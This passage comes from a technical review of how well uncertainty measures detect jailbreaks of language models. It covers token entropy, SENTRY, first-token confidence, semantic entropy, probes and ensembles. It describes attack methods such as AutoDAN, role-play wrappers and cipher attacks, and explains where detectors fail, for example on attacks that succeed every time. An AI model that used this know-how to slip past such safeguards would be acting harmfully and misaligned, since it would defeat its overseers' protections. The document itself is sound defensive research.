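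Longer answers may explain this pattern. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token can't exceed about 10. The reported figures are higher, so they must be totals over whole answers, which tend to grow with length. The paper doesn't mention any correction for this. Rubenbauer and colleagues later found that the 7B model's refusals had a median length of about 210 tokens, while Steindl and colleagues allowed answers of up to 600. If the jailbroken answers ran to that limit, length alone could nearly triple the total, which is about as much as it rose.

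In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by averaging entropy over the tokens of each answer. They tested four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 jailbreak attempts and compared refusals with harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average entropy was 0.48 for refusals and 1.16 for harmful answers. Harmful answers also had higher entropy on the other three models, by 0.37 to 0.50.

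Despite the difference in averages, harmful answers and refusals overlap a lot in entropy. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the best threshold would flag only 30 percentage points more of the harmful answers than of the refusals. The comparison also leaves out answers to harmless questions, which a detector should not flag. Refusals are close to stock phrases, so almost any freely written text might have higher entropy, including a harmless answer such as a recipe.

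### SENTRY: ten tokens of an answer

Rubenbauer and colleagues did include harmless questions. Their detector, SENTRY, needs only the first ten tokens of the model's answer. It computes a score called TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning:

TokenSAR = Σ −ln p(token | prompt, earlier tokens) × weight(token)

To find a token's weight, the program deletes the token and measures how similar the shortened sentence is to the original. It compares them using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meanings. The token's importance is 1 minus this similarity. Its weight is its importance divided by the total for all tokens, so the weights sum to 1.

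Suppose an answer begins "Mix the flour", and the model gave these words probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. If their weights are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.22, or about 0.49. With equal weights it would be 0.34. The weighted score is higher because the model was least sure of "Mix", which has the largest weight.

SENTRY has the model pick its most probable token at every step, so the score depends only on the probabilities of those tokens. It measures low confidence rather than the spread of the whole distribution, although the two usually go together. SENTRY's full name includes "semantic entropy", but the score isn't semantic entropy because it doesn't compare the meanings of several answers.

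The threshold is the 75th percentile of the scores of harmless prompts. Setting it requires no examples of attacks, which is an advantage, but it necessarily flags a quarter of the harmless prompts used to set it.

For each model, Rubenbauer and colleagues used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreak prompts. They searched the start of each answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and counted the request as answered if they found none. The table gives the average score over the middle half of each group:

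| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Plain harmful answered | Jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

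A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 64%, and a score of 0.15 to about 86%. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak (a recall of 1.00), and 72% of the prompts it flagged were successful jailbreaks (a precision of 0.72), which means about 19 false alarms among the other 100 prompts. Without the importance weights, recall was the same but precision fell to 0.53, or about 44 false alarms, so the weighting helped considerably on this model.

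These results look better than they are, because each model was tested on only one jailbreak. The researchers put 50 different requests into the same elaborate wrapper, which combined role-play with inserted noise words and rules about the answer, and they used a different wrapper only for Llama 2. On the DeepSeek model, the first and third quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, which suggests that most of its answers began in almost the same way. A larger test used 200 prompts of each type, based on the XSTest dataset, and SENTRY did about as well on the Llama models and Mistral. But the researchers kept the same wrappers, so the larger test provides little evidence about other attacks.

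The threshold may not work for other harmless prompts either. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold calculated from the 50 harmless prompts was 0.21. Rubenbauer and colleagues then scored 2,000 prompts from another dataset that the model had not refused, and the average score was 0.24. They conclude that 50 prompts generalise fairly well, but a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag more than half of the 2,000. Some of the 2,000 may also have been harmful requests that the model answered, because the researchers labelled them harmless using the same keyword search.

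Keyword labels can be wrong in other cases too. *JailbreakLens* (2024) describes jailbroken answers that open with an apology and a refusal but later give useful instructions. A keyword search of the first ten tokens would label these successful attacks as failures.

#### Where the score falls instead of rising

Jailbreak prompts scored lower than harmless ones on both Vicuna and Falcon3, but for different reasons. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak prompt, and refusals tend to have low scores. If the aim is to catch only successful attacks, SENTRY was correct not to flag the prompts Falcon3 refused.

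SENTRY's real failure was on Vicuna, where its recall was 0.33. Vicuna answered 96% of the jailbreak prompts, which scored 0.16, compared with 0.19 for harmless prompts. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, since their method relies on a side effect of that training. On this view, SENTRY needs a model that has learned to refuse, so it can't make up for missing safety training.

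#### The comparison with Llama Guard

The researchers also compared SENTRY with Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model from Meta. Llama Guard had a precision of 0.86 but a recall of only 0.50 on answers from Llama 3 8B, and its recall was 0.02 on answers from Llama 2.

This comparison handicaps Llama Guard, which was also given only the first ten tokens of each answer. Llama Guard looks for harmful content, but the first ten tokens of a harmful answer may contain only a greeting or a restatement of the task. Rubenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that it needs much more text. It can also classify the prompt before the model answers. The result shows that SENTRY can decide earlier, which saves computation, but not that it would beat a guard model used normally. Even with ten tokens, Llama Guard did far better than SENTRY on Vicuna in the smaller test.

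### Free Jailbreak Detection: a single token

The first token of the response may carry much of the signal by itself. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a harmless prompt usually left one or two likely candidates for that token, whereas an attack left more. They trained a classifier on the probabilities of the first five tokens instead of using a simple threshold, so they had to collect examples of attacks.

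*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* presents a simpler method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD). It adds a short, harmless instruction to the start of the prompt, such as a reminder that the model is a good assistant. It then flags the prompt if the model's confidence in its first token is too low:

confidence = highest value of softmax(logits / τ)

Softmax turns logits, the model's raw scores for the possible tokens, into probabilities. A temperature τ above 1 flattens those probabilities and can change which of two prompts looks more certain. In the researchers' example, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a top probability of 0.73, while logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, these fall to 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The second set loses more because it has two strong alternatives, a pattern the researchers also observed with jailbreak prompts.

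The added instruction matters much more than the temperature. The table shows AUROC against AutoDAN, an automated attack that evolves readable prompts. Both columns use temperature scaling:

| Model | First-token confidence | With the added instruction (FJD) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.05 | 0.94 |

An AUROC of 0.05 means that Vicuna 13B was almost always *more* confident at the start of a jailbroken answer than at the start of a harmless one. AutoDAN searches for prompts that make a chosen compliant opening as probable as possible, so we would expect high confidence in the first token when the search succeeds. Such an attack belongs in the bottom row of the two-way table at the start of this section.

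The researchers think the one-sentence instruction helps because a harmless prompt leaves the model free to attend to it, which raises the model's confidence, while a jailbreak prompt takes up most of the model's attention. When they traced which parts of the input influenced Vicuna 7B's first token, the instruction did contribute more on harmless prompts. FJD therefore seems to measure how the instruction changes the model's confidence at least as much as it measures the model's original uncertainty.

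FJD also detected an attack that has the model converse in a cipher, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99. Perplexity had an AUROC of at most 0.03 on the same attack, because the attack's fixed format was easier to predict than harmless prompts. FJD needs very little extra computation, since the model has to produce a first token anyway.

The method still depends on some attack examples, because the researchers chose the temperature that gave the best detection on training data, and measuring detection requires attacks. A stronger version learns the added instruction from labelled jailbreak prompts. It raised AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.997 against AutoDAN, which was in its training set, and to 0.93 against the cipher attack, which was not.

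### Entropy inside the model

A detector can also measure entropy while the model processes the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues compare the entropy at each token with its usual level in the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a service gives its model. They keep a running total of the excess, which can't fall below zero, and flag the prompt if the total grows too large. An isolated spike therefore has less effect than a sustained rise.

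The test used machine-made suffixes and harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexity of fluent attacks. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.91 on six models. But on Llama 2 7B, the same running total worked better with the improbability of the actual tokens than with entropy, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.88. Most of the gain came from accumulating evidence over many tokens, and entropy was not essential.

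Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for a similar pattern deeper inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and the model normally turns only the last layer's vectors into next-token probabilities. A technique called the logit lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer:

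probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W × vector at layer ℓ)

Here W is the matrix that the model applies after its last layer. The result roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped at the layer being examined. Nikolenko and colleagues computed the entropy of these predictions at every token of a prompt, for eight layers of each model.

They then asked whether the average entropy or its direction of change was more useful. Suppose the entropy over five tokens is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for one prompt and 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for another. Both average 3, but the first falls at all four steps and the second at only two. The researchers call the share of steps in the expected direction monotonicity, so if the expected direction is down, these prompts score 1.0 and 0.5. The expected direction for harmful prompts was down on Llama and Qwen3 but up on Gemma, so anyone using the score on a new model first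 needs harmful examples to determine the direction.

These are the AUROC values for monotonicity at a layer about 69% of the way through each model:

| Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.741 |
| UltraChat | HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.725 |
| UltraChat | StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.797 | 0.704 |
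| WildJailbreak | AdvBench | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.803 |
| WildJailbreak | HarmBench | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.801 |
| Mean of these six | | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| JailbreakBench | Mean of all three | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

On a typical pairing, UltraChat against AdvBench, average entropy at the same layer scored only 0.67 on Llama, compared with 0.97 for monotonicity. The advantage of trends is less general than this pairing suggests. At the last layer, average entropy scored about 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen3 across the six pairings, nearly as well as monotonicity and without the logit lens. On Gemma, the single highest entropy in the prompt scored 0.84 at the layer used in the table, higher than monotonicity's 0.76. These alternative scores may be somewhat inflated, because the appendix seems to report the better direction for each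 comparison.

The most informative row of the table is the last, where JailbreakBench's harmless prompts replace the everyday ones. These prompts touch on sensitive subjects, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. With them, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.941 to 0.348, which is worse than guessing. Against StrongREJECT it was 0.09, so the harmless prompts nearly always scored as more "harmful" than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score reflects how a prompt is composed, not whether it is harmful. That seems right, and it makes the near-perfect figures higher in the table hard to trust as evidence that the score detects harm.

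A more basic problem is that the study doesn't test jailbreak detection in the sense used here, despite its title. The prompts it took from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT were plain harmful requests, not jailbreak prompts. The Llama and Gemma models were also base versions, which have had no safety training for a jailbreak to get round. The study leaves safety-trained models to future work.

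### Ignorance or conflict?

Rubenbauer and colleagues say they quantify epistemic uncertainty, but their formula can't isolate it because a single model's next-token probabilities mix it with aleatoric uncertainty. Nikolenko and colleagues don't claim to measure epistemic uncertainty, and they note that wording, length and calibration all affect entropy.

Alternatively, the model may have learned two responses, and the prompt triggers both. The apologies that turn into instructions in *JailbreakLens* seem to fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues also found that entropy was lowest on words acknowledging a risk and highest on words agreeing to help. The appendix to *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* offers both explanations: a jailbroken model may still give refusal a high probability, and jailbreak prompts may be out of distribution relative to the training data.

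Uncertainty caused by a conflict is also epistemic in one sense, because more safety training on similar prompts would resolve it. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If unfamiliarity raises entropy, strange but harmless prompts should raise it too, and attacks that exploit mismatched generalization should be the easiest to detect. If conflict raises entropy, the increase should depend on how well the model has learned to refuse, and should shrink as an attack becomes more effective.

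FJD's results give little support to the idea that unfamiliarity alone makes the model less sure. The researchers sorted 28 hand-written attacks by the two causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues proposed. AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97 for competing objectives and from 0.79 to 0.95 for mismatched generalization, so attacks of the second kind, which are supposedly unfamiliar to the model, were no easier to catch. Vicuna's results also fit the conflict explanation, since a model that seldom refuses has little conflict between answering and refusing.

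Mistral and the DeepSeek model fit this explanation less well. They answered 62% and 94% of plain harmful requests, respectively, yet SENTRY's wrapper raised their scores to about five and seven times the level for harmless prompts. Because the wrapper had so little refusal to overcome, its strangeness seems a likelier cause of the increase. This evidence is shaky, because the keyword search works poorly on Mistral, and ten tokens may be too few to show whether a reasoning model will refuse.

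Putting harmless requests in the same wrapper and checking whether the score rises just as much would help settle the matter, but the experiments on SENTRY and FJD didn't include this control. Until somebody runs it, conflict is the better explanation for models with strong safety training, because it accounts for the failures as well as the successes. It also implies that these detectors work best on attacks that only partly overcome a refusal, since more effective attacks leave less conflict to detect.

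## Do repeated answers to a jailbreak disagree in meaning?

If a jailbreak prompt leaves a model likely to either refuse or help, asking several times should show it, because the model will refuse on some attempts and comply on others. The entropy of single tokens is a less direct measure, because it can be high when the model is choosing between "I'm sorry" and "I can't" as the opening of a refusal.

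Semantic entropy measures how much several answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to predict when a model would answer questions wrongly. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a detector of confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary answers. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one attempt and a wrong variant on the next.

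### How semantic entropy works

The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = − Σ p(group) × log₂ p(group)

Here p(group) is the total probability of the answers in a group. If a service doesn't provide its model's probabilities, we can use the share of sampled answers in the group instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well. The base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

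Kuhn and colleagues illustrate grouping answers by meaning with a model that is asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 1.36 bits. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping them leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits.

Researchers usually use a smaller language model to classify whether one answer entails another. The input must include the question, since "Paris" on its own doesn't entail anything about France. When Kuhn and colleagues checked the model's classifications against 300 hand-labelled cases, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

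The method does reasonably well at its original task of picking out wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. They don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They also exclude models that are confidently wrong because their training systematically produces dangerous behaviour, which they consider a different problem with similar symptoms. A jailbreak that works every time looks more like this problem than like a confabulation.

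### Ten answers to one prompt

Suppose we sort ten answers to a harmful prompt by whether the model refuses, complies or hedges, for instance by giving a vague answer full of warnings:

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| All refuse | 0 |
| 9 refuse, 1 complies | 0.47 |
| 5 refuse, 3 comply, 2 hedge | 1.49 |
| 1 refuses, 9 comply | 0.47 |
| All comply | 0 |

The entropy for the middle row is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits. A detector with a threshold of 1 bit would flag only this prompt. It would let through the attack that works every time, which is the one a defender most needs to stop, along with ordinary questions that the model always answers. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so nine refusals and one harmful answer score the same as nine harmful answers and one refusal.

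Ten samples can also agree by chance. If a model complies with a prompt 80% of the time, all ten answers will comply in about 11% of tests. This rises to 60% of tests at 95% compliance and 90% at 99% compliance. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found the same problem in question answering, where discrete semantic entropy is underestimated at typical sample sizes because rare meanings are missing from the sample. Their correction uses a method from ecology that estimates the number of unseen species from the number seen only once. Ten answers with the same meaning still score zero after the correction, because no meaning appears only once.

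In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plain harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request from each model. An AI judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. The other 72% to 82% received the same label all 20 times, mostly refusal, so their entropy over the three labels would be zero.

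In Larsen's tests, answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while answers to requests containing words such as "bomb" tended to be more stable than average. A detector based on disagreement might therefore react more strongly to a request for song lyrics than to one for a weapon. Larsen didn't test jailbreak prompts, which may well produce conflicting answers more often than plain requests do.

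Larsen's results also depend on temperature, which controls how random each answer is. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose five answers received mixed labels rose from 5% at a temperature of 0 to 24% at a temperature of 1. Farquhar and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1. A service that runs its model at a lower temperature would have to generate its test answers at a higher temperature than the answer the user sees, or accept that fewer prompts will show disagreement.

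### What counts as the same meaning?

The score of zero for ten compliant answers assumes that we group answers by what the model does. The original method is stricter, because it requires answers in the same group to entail each other. That works for "Paris" and "It's Paris", but two long answers to the same request rarely match in every detail. If ten compliant answers all differ in content, strict grouping puts each in its own group and gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, the highest score possible for ten samples.

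Strict grouping would therefore catch some attacks that work every time, but it would also flag many harmless prompts. Ten different versions of a tavern argument scene would score 3.32 bits as well. Grouping by behaviour avoids those false alarms but misses the attacks. No choice of strictness solves both problems, because ten different harmful answers show the same pattern of disagreement as ten different tavern scenes.

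Grouping answers by meaning can fail even when the answers are short and factual. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service launched. The model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the grouping step treated these as different meanings, so a consistent answer looked like a confabulation. For biographies, they had to break each text into separate factual claims, write questions about each claim and sample new answers to those questions. This seems hard to do for a story or a refusal.

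Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that semantic entropy and its relatives are forms of clustering, which measure whether a model's answers agree with each other and can't show whether those answers are correct. A model that repeats the same mistake therefore looks certain. They also found that different measures rate different questions as most uncertain. On one model and one set of questions, the 10% that semantic entropy rated most uncertain and the 10% that a related method rated most uncertain had only about a quarter of their questions in common.

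Their argument is about factual error, but it applies at least as well to jailbreaks. A fully jailbroken model gives consistent answers, so we can't tell from their agreement that it should have refused.

### The Consistency Confound

*The Consistency Confound* (2025) directly tested semantic entropy as a jailbreak detector. The study came from a system of AI agents that Trehan and Chopra built to carry out research with little human help, as they describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026). One of the system's ideas was that jailbreak prompts would produce a mixture of refusals, compliant answers and hedges. The detector did badly in the first experiments, so the system changed the project to investigate why the detector failed.

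The study used Llama and Qwen models and prompts from JailbreakBench and HarmBench. Semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. The study attributes 73% to 97% of these misses to what it calls the consistency confound, in which well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time, so their answers agree and the entropy is low. This fits the finding by Shen and colleagues that models are more certain of their words when they refuse than when they give harmful answers.

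Simpler measures of similarity between answers consistently did better than semantic entropy. The plan included two of them: BERTScore, which compares texts word by word using vectors, and the spread of the vectors that represent whole answers. Unlike these two, semantic entropy needs a cut-off for when two answers count as the same, and it was extremely sensitive to such settings in the study.

There are several reasons not to read too much into these numbers:

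- The detector grouped answers by the similarity of their vectors instead of testing for entailment. A refusal and a compliant answer about the same topic may have similar vectors, in which case a loose cut-off would merge them and hide the disagreement.
- Two families of models are a small sample, and the comparison did not include stronger detectors that also need only a model's answers.
- A miss rate depends on the threshold. A detector that flagged 5% of all prompts at random would miss 95% of attacks.
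- AI agents did almost all the work. Trehan and Chopra rate the experimental design, the execution and the writing as at least 95% AI, and people had to step in to identify degenerate outputs and tone down the claims.

The paper passed a code audit and reviews by three AI reviewers and one human at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The human reviewer considered it technically sound but limited in scope, and the conference accepted it as a borderline case.

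The study may also have tested few actual jailbreaks. Its hypotheses compare harmful with benign prompts from JailbreakBench and also use HarmBench's contextual prompts, which pair a request with background text. The system originally planned to test the detector against Tree of Attacks, an automated method for finding jailbreak prompts, but the revised hypotheses omit that test. If most of the prompts were plain harmful requests, we would expect well-trained models to refuse them uniformly.

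#### Is a refused prompt a miss?

The study counts a harmful prompt as missed even if the model refused it every time. A defender who only wants to prevent harmful answers doesn't need to flag such a prompt. The same is true of the jailbreak prompts that Falcon3 refused in the tests of SENTRY.

Removing the refused prompts changes the results a great deal, but the reported ranges are too wide to show by how much. In the best case, the detector misses 85 of 100 harmful prompts, and uniform refusals explain 97% of those misses. Without the refused prompts, it catches 15 and misses about 3, a detection rate of 85%. In the worst case, it misses 98 and refusals explain 73%, so it catches 2 and misses about 26, a rate of 7%. This rough calculation assumes that the extremes of the two ranges go together and that no flagged prompt was refused every time. The headline figure is therefore consistent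 with semantic entropy being either a fairly good detector of successful attacks or a nearly useless one.

A low entropy score on a failed jailbreak is a bigger problem for a defender who wants to find people attempting attacks, because it doesn't flag someone who may return with a better jailbreak. But the defender can easily recognise uniform refusals without entropy, by checking whether the model refused.

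A more serious objection to semantic entropy as a jailbreak defence is that a guard model might make better use of the same answers. The detector needs ten complete answers to compute a score, but it uses almost nothing in them except whether they agree. A guard model could read those answers and might classify all ten as harmful, a case that entropy necessarily misses when we group answers by behaviour. Semantic entropy is therefore worth using only if it catches jailbreaks that the guard model misses. The study's original plan included a test of this, which aimed to catch more than 20% of the jailbreaks missed by the guard model WildGuard, but the revised list omits that test too.

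### Predicting disagreement without sampling

Generating ten answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid most of this computation by training a probe, which is a small classifier, on a model's hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute. The probe predicts whether the semantic entropy would be high or low.

The training set comes from sampling ten answers to each question and computing their semantic entropy. A cut-off then divides the scores into a high and a low group, chosen so that the scores in each group are as close as possible to that group's average. The probe learns to predict the group from a hidden state, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. One version uses the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, so it can give a result before the model writes anything.

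Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) adapted this idea to jailbreaks in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*. Their probe is a small neural network that reads hidden states from several layers together, also before the answer begins. They tested it on Llama 3.2 3B with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, and report an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7%. They say it needs a hundredth of the computation of defences based on repeated sampling.

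The costs compare as follows:

| Method | Full answers generated for each prompt checked | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | Up to 45 comparisons between pairs of answers |
| *The Consistency Confound* | 5 or 10 | Grouping by vector similarity |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0 | One pass over the prompt, after training on 10 answers per question |
| Safety-weighted probe | 0 | One pass over the prompt, after training on sampled answers |

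Comparing the answers takes little compute relative to generating them, because the model that tests for entailment is small. The probes need sampled answers only during training.

#### Where safety enters

The AUROC of 0.989 does not refute *The Consistency Confound*, because the two studies measured different things. Yigit and colleagues train their probe to predict "safety-aware" entropy scores, which they derive from groups of sampled answers, rather than ordinary semantic entropy.

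Ordinary entropy doesn't measure safety. It gives ten refusals and ten harmful answers the same score, so a safety-aware version needs an outside judgement of which answers are safe. That judgement could come from a person, a guard model or a list of typical refusal phrases.

One way to combine safety with entropy in a score is to multiply each group's term in the formula by a weight that is higher for more harmful answers. This would raise the score of a mixed set in which some answers are harmful. It would not raise the score of an attack that always works, because a single group has a probability of 1, log₂ 1 is 0, and any weight times 0 is 0. A score that catches this attack has to include something else, such as the share of harmful answers. That share would then flag the most dangerous prompts without any contribution from entropy.

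Plain semantic entropy needs neither training nor examples of attacks, which is what made these detectors attractive. The safety-weighted probe isn't unsupervised in this sense, because it learns from scores that already include a judgement about safety. Even a probe for ordinary semantic entropy would need some attack prompts in its training set, since it can't learn to detect a conflict between refusing and complying if none of its examples cause one.

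The probe's high accuracy may also have little to do with uncertainty. The hidden state at the end of a prompt contains a lot of information about its topic, and topic alone may separate many harmful prompts from benign ones. In experiments by Shen and colleagues on the same Llama model, the entropy of the answers only weakly distinguished harmful answers from refusals. That was a different task, but the large gap between the two results suggests that the probe relies on more than the model's uncertainty.

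A direct test would train an identical probe on the labels "harmful" and "benign" and compare the two probes on kinds of attack that neither has seen. Kossen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for factual questions. Their entropy probes generalized better to new sets of questions than probes trained to predict whether the answers were correct, although sampling ten answers still worked better than either. They suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness depends on facts outside it. That advantage may be smaller for jailbreaks, since the prompt often shows whether a request is harmful.

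## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods disagree about jailbreak prompts?

Sampling ten answers from one model shows how much its answers vary, but not whether its training data settled the question. A model that learned the wrong response to a prompt may repeat it ten times. One way to look for gaps in the data is to compare several models trained on the same examples. The models should agree on questions the examples settled, but may give different answers to those they didn't.

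An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and researchers treat disagreement among its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods apply the same idea to a single model. They keep a distribution of parameter settings that fit the training data reasonably well, rather than only the best setting, and check whether the resulting predictions differ.

### Splitting the uncertainty

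Suppose three guard models each give a probability that a prompt is unsafe. Their total uncertainty splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the members is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member to trust, and researchers usually treat it as aleatoric. Mutual information is the epistemic part. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes it as how much we would expect our uncertainty about the prediction to fall if we learned the model's true parameters. It is zero when all the members give the same probabilities.

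| Members' probabilities of "unsafe" | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.98, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |

In the second row, a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.29 bits and a probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, so the members' average entropy is 0.52 bits. The other 0.48 bits of the 1-bit total come from disagreement between the members. The first two rows have the same average probability and therefore the same total entropy, so a detector that used only the combined prediction couldn't tell them apart.

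Disagreement could be most useful in the third row. One guard classifies the prompt as an attack and the other two do not, so their average is 0.34 and the prompt would pass at a threshold of 0.5. A detector that also checked mutual information would flag it.

In the last row, all three guards give the prompt a high probability of being safe. If it is actually an attack, all three miss it, and their probabilities look the same as they would for a harmless question.

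The same formula works for a chat model if we replace the two labels with the possible next tokens. But different wordings of the same refusal would then count as disagreement, so guard models make a cleaner test.

### Where the several models come from

The simplest method is to train several models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five neural networks. Each is trained on the full training set, but with different random initial parameters and a different order of examples. The ensemble then averages their predicted probabilities.

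They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which is common with other kinds of ensemble, but this made the results worse. The usual resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and neural networks tend to need all the data they can get. The paper reports that the ensembles were more uncertain on out-of-distribution examples than on familiar ones.

Training five large language models from scratch is usually too expensive, although training five small guard models is affordable. Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one model. Dropout switches off random units of a network at each training step to help prevent overfitting, and developers normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. If we leave dropout on and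 run the same input ten times, we get predictions from ten slightly different networks.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt the Bayesian interpretation of dropout when the dropout rate isn't tuned on the training data, because a Bayesian distribution over parameters has to depend on that data. They find it more natural to think of dropout as an ensemble whose members share parameters. A practical obstacle is that many popular language models don't include dropout, as Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection*.

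#### Adapters

Most methods for large language models vary only a small add-on called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a correction:

new weights = W + B × A

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so the correction has only about 65,000 numbers to learn. An adapter ensemble trains several such corrections from different random starts and attaches them to the same frozen model.

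Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, need only one adapter. They use a Laplace approximation, which puts a bell curve around the trained values of the adapter's parameters. The width of the curve depends on how sharply the fit to the training data worsens as a parameter moves away from its trained value:

variance = 1 / (curvature + prior precision)

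For a single parameter, prior precision expresses how strongly we expected the parameter to be near zero before seeing any data. If the prior precision is 1 and the data give a curvature of 99, the variance is 0.01, so the parameter can hardly move. If the data don't constrain the parameter, the curvature is 0 and the variance is 1. A prompt whose label depends on an unconstrained parameter will get widely varying predictions, which is what we want for a prompt unlike anything in the training set.

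Yang and colleagues had to simplify this calculation because their adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have about 6 million parameters, and the full curvature matrix would have an entry for every pair of parameters. They also approximated the model as linear near its trained parameters, which let them compute how much its output scores would vary and sample scores directly from the resulting distribution.

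#### Noise

Liu and colleagues do no extra training. Each time the model generates an answer, they add a little random noise to the activations in some of its layers, with one setting controlling the size of the noise. This has roughly the same effect as changing a few of the model's parameters. The method takes little compute, but the noise is the same size whether or not the training data determined a parameter precisely, so it is a much cruder way than the Laplace approximation to guess which alternative models are plausible.

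### What they showed on unfamiliar text

Yang and colleagues compared several of these methods on text. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, and tested it on other sets. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

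| Test questions | Ordinary adapter | Monte Carlo dropout | Three adapters | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
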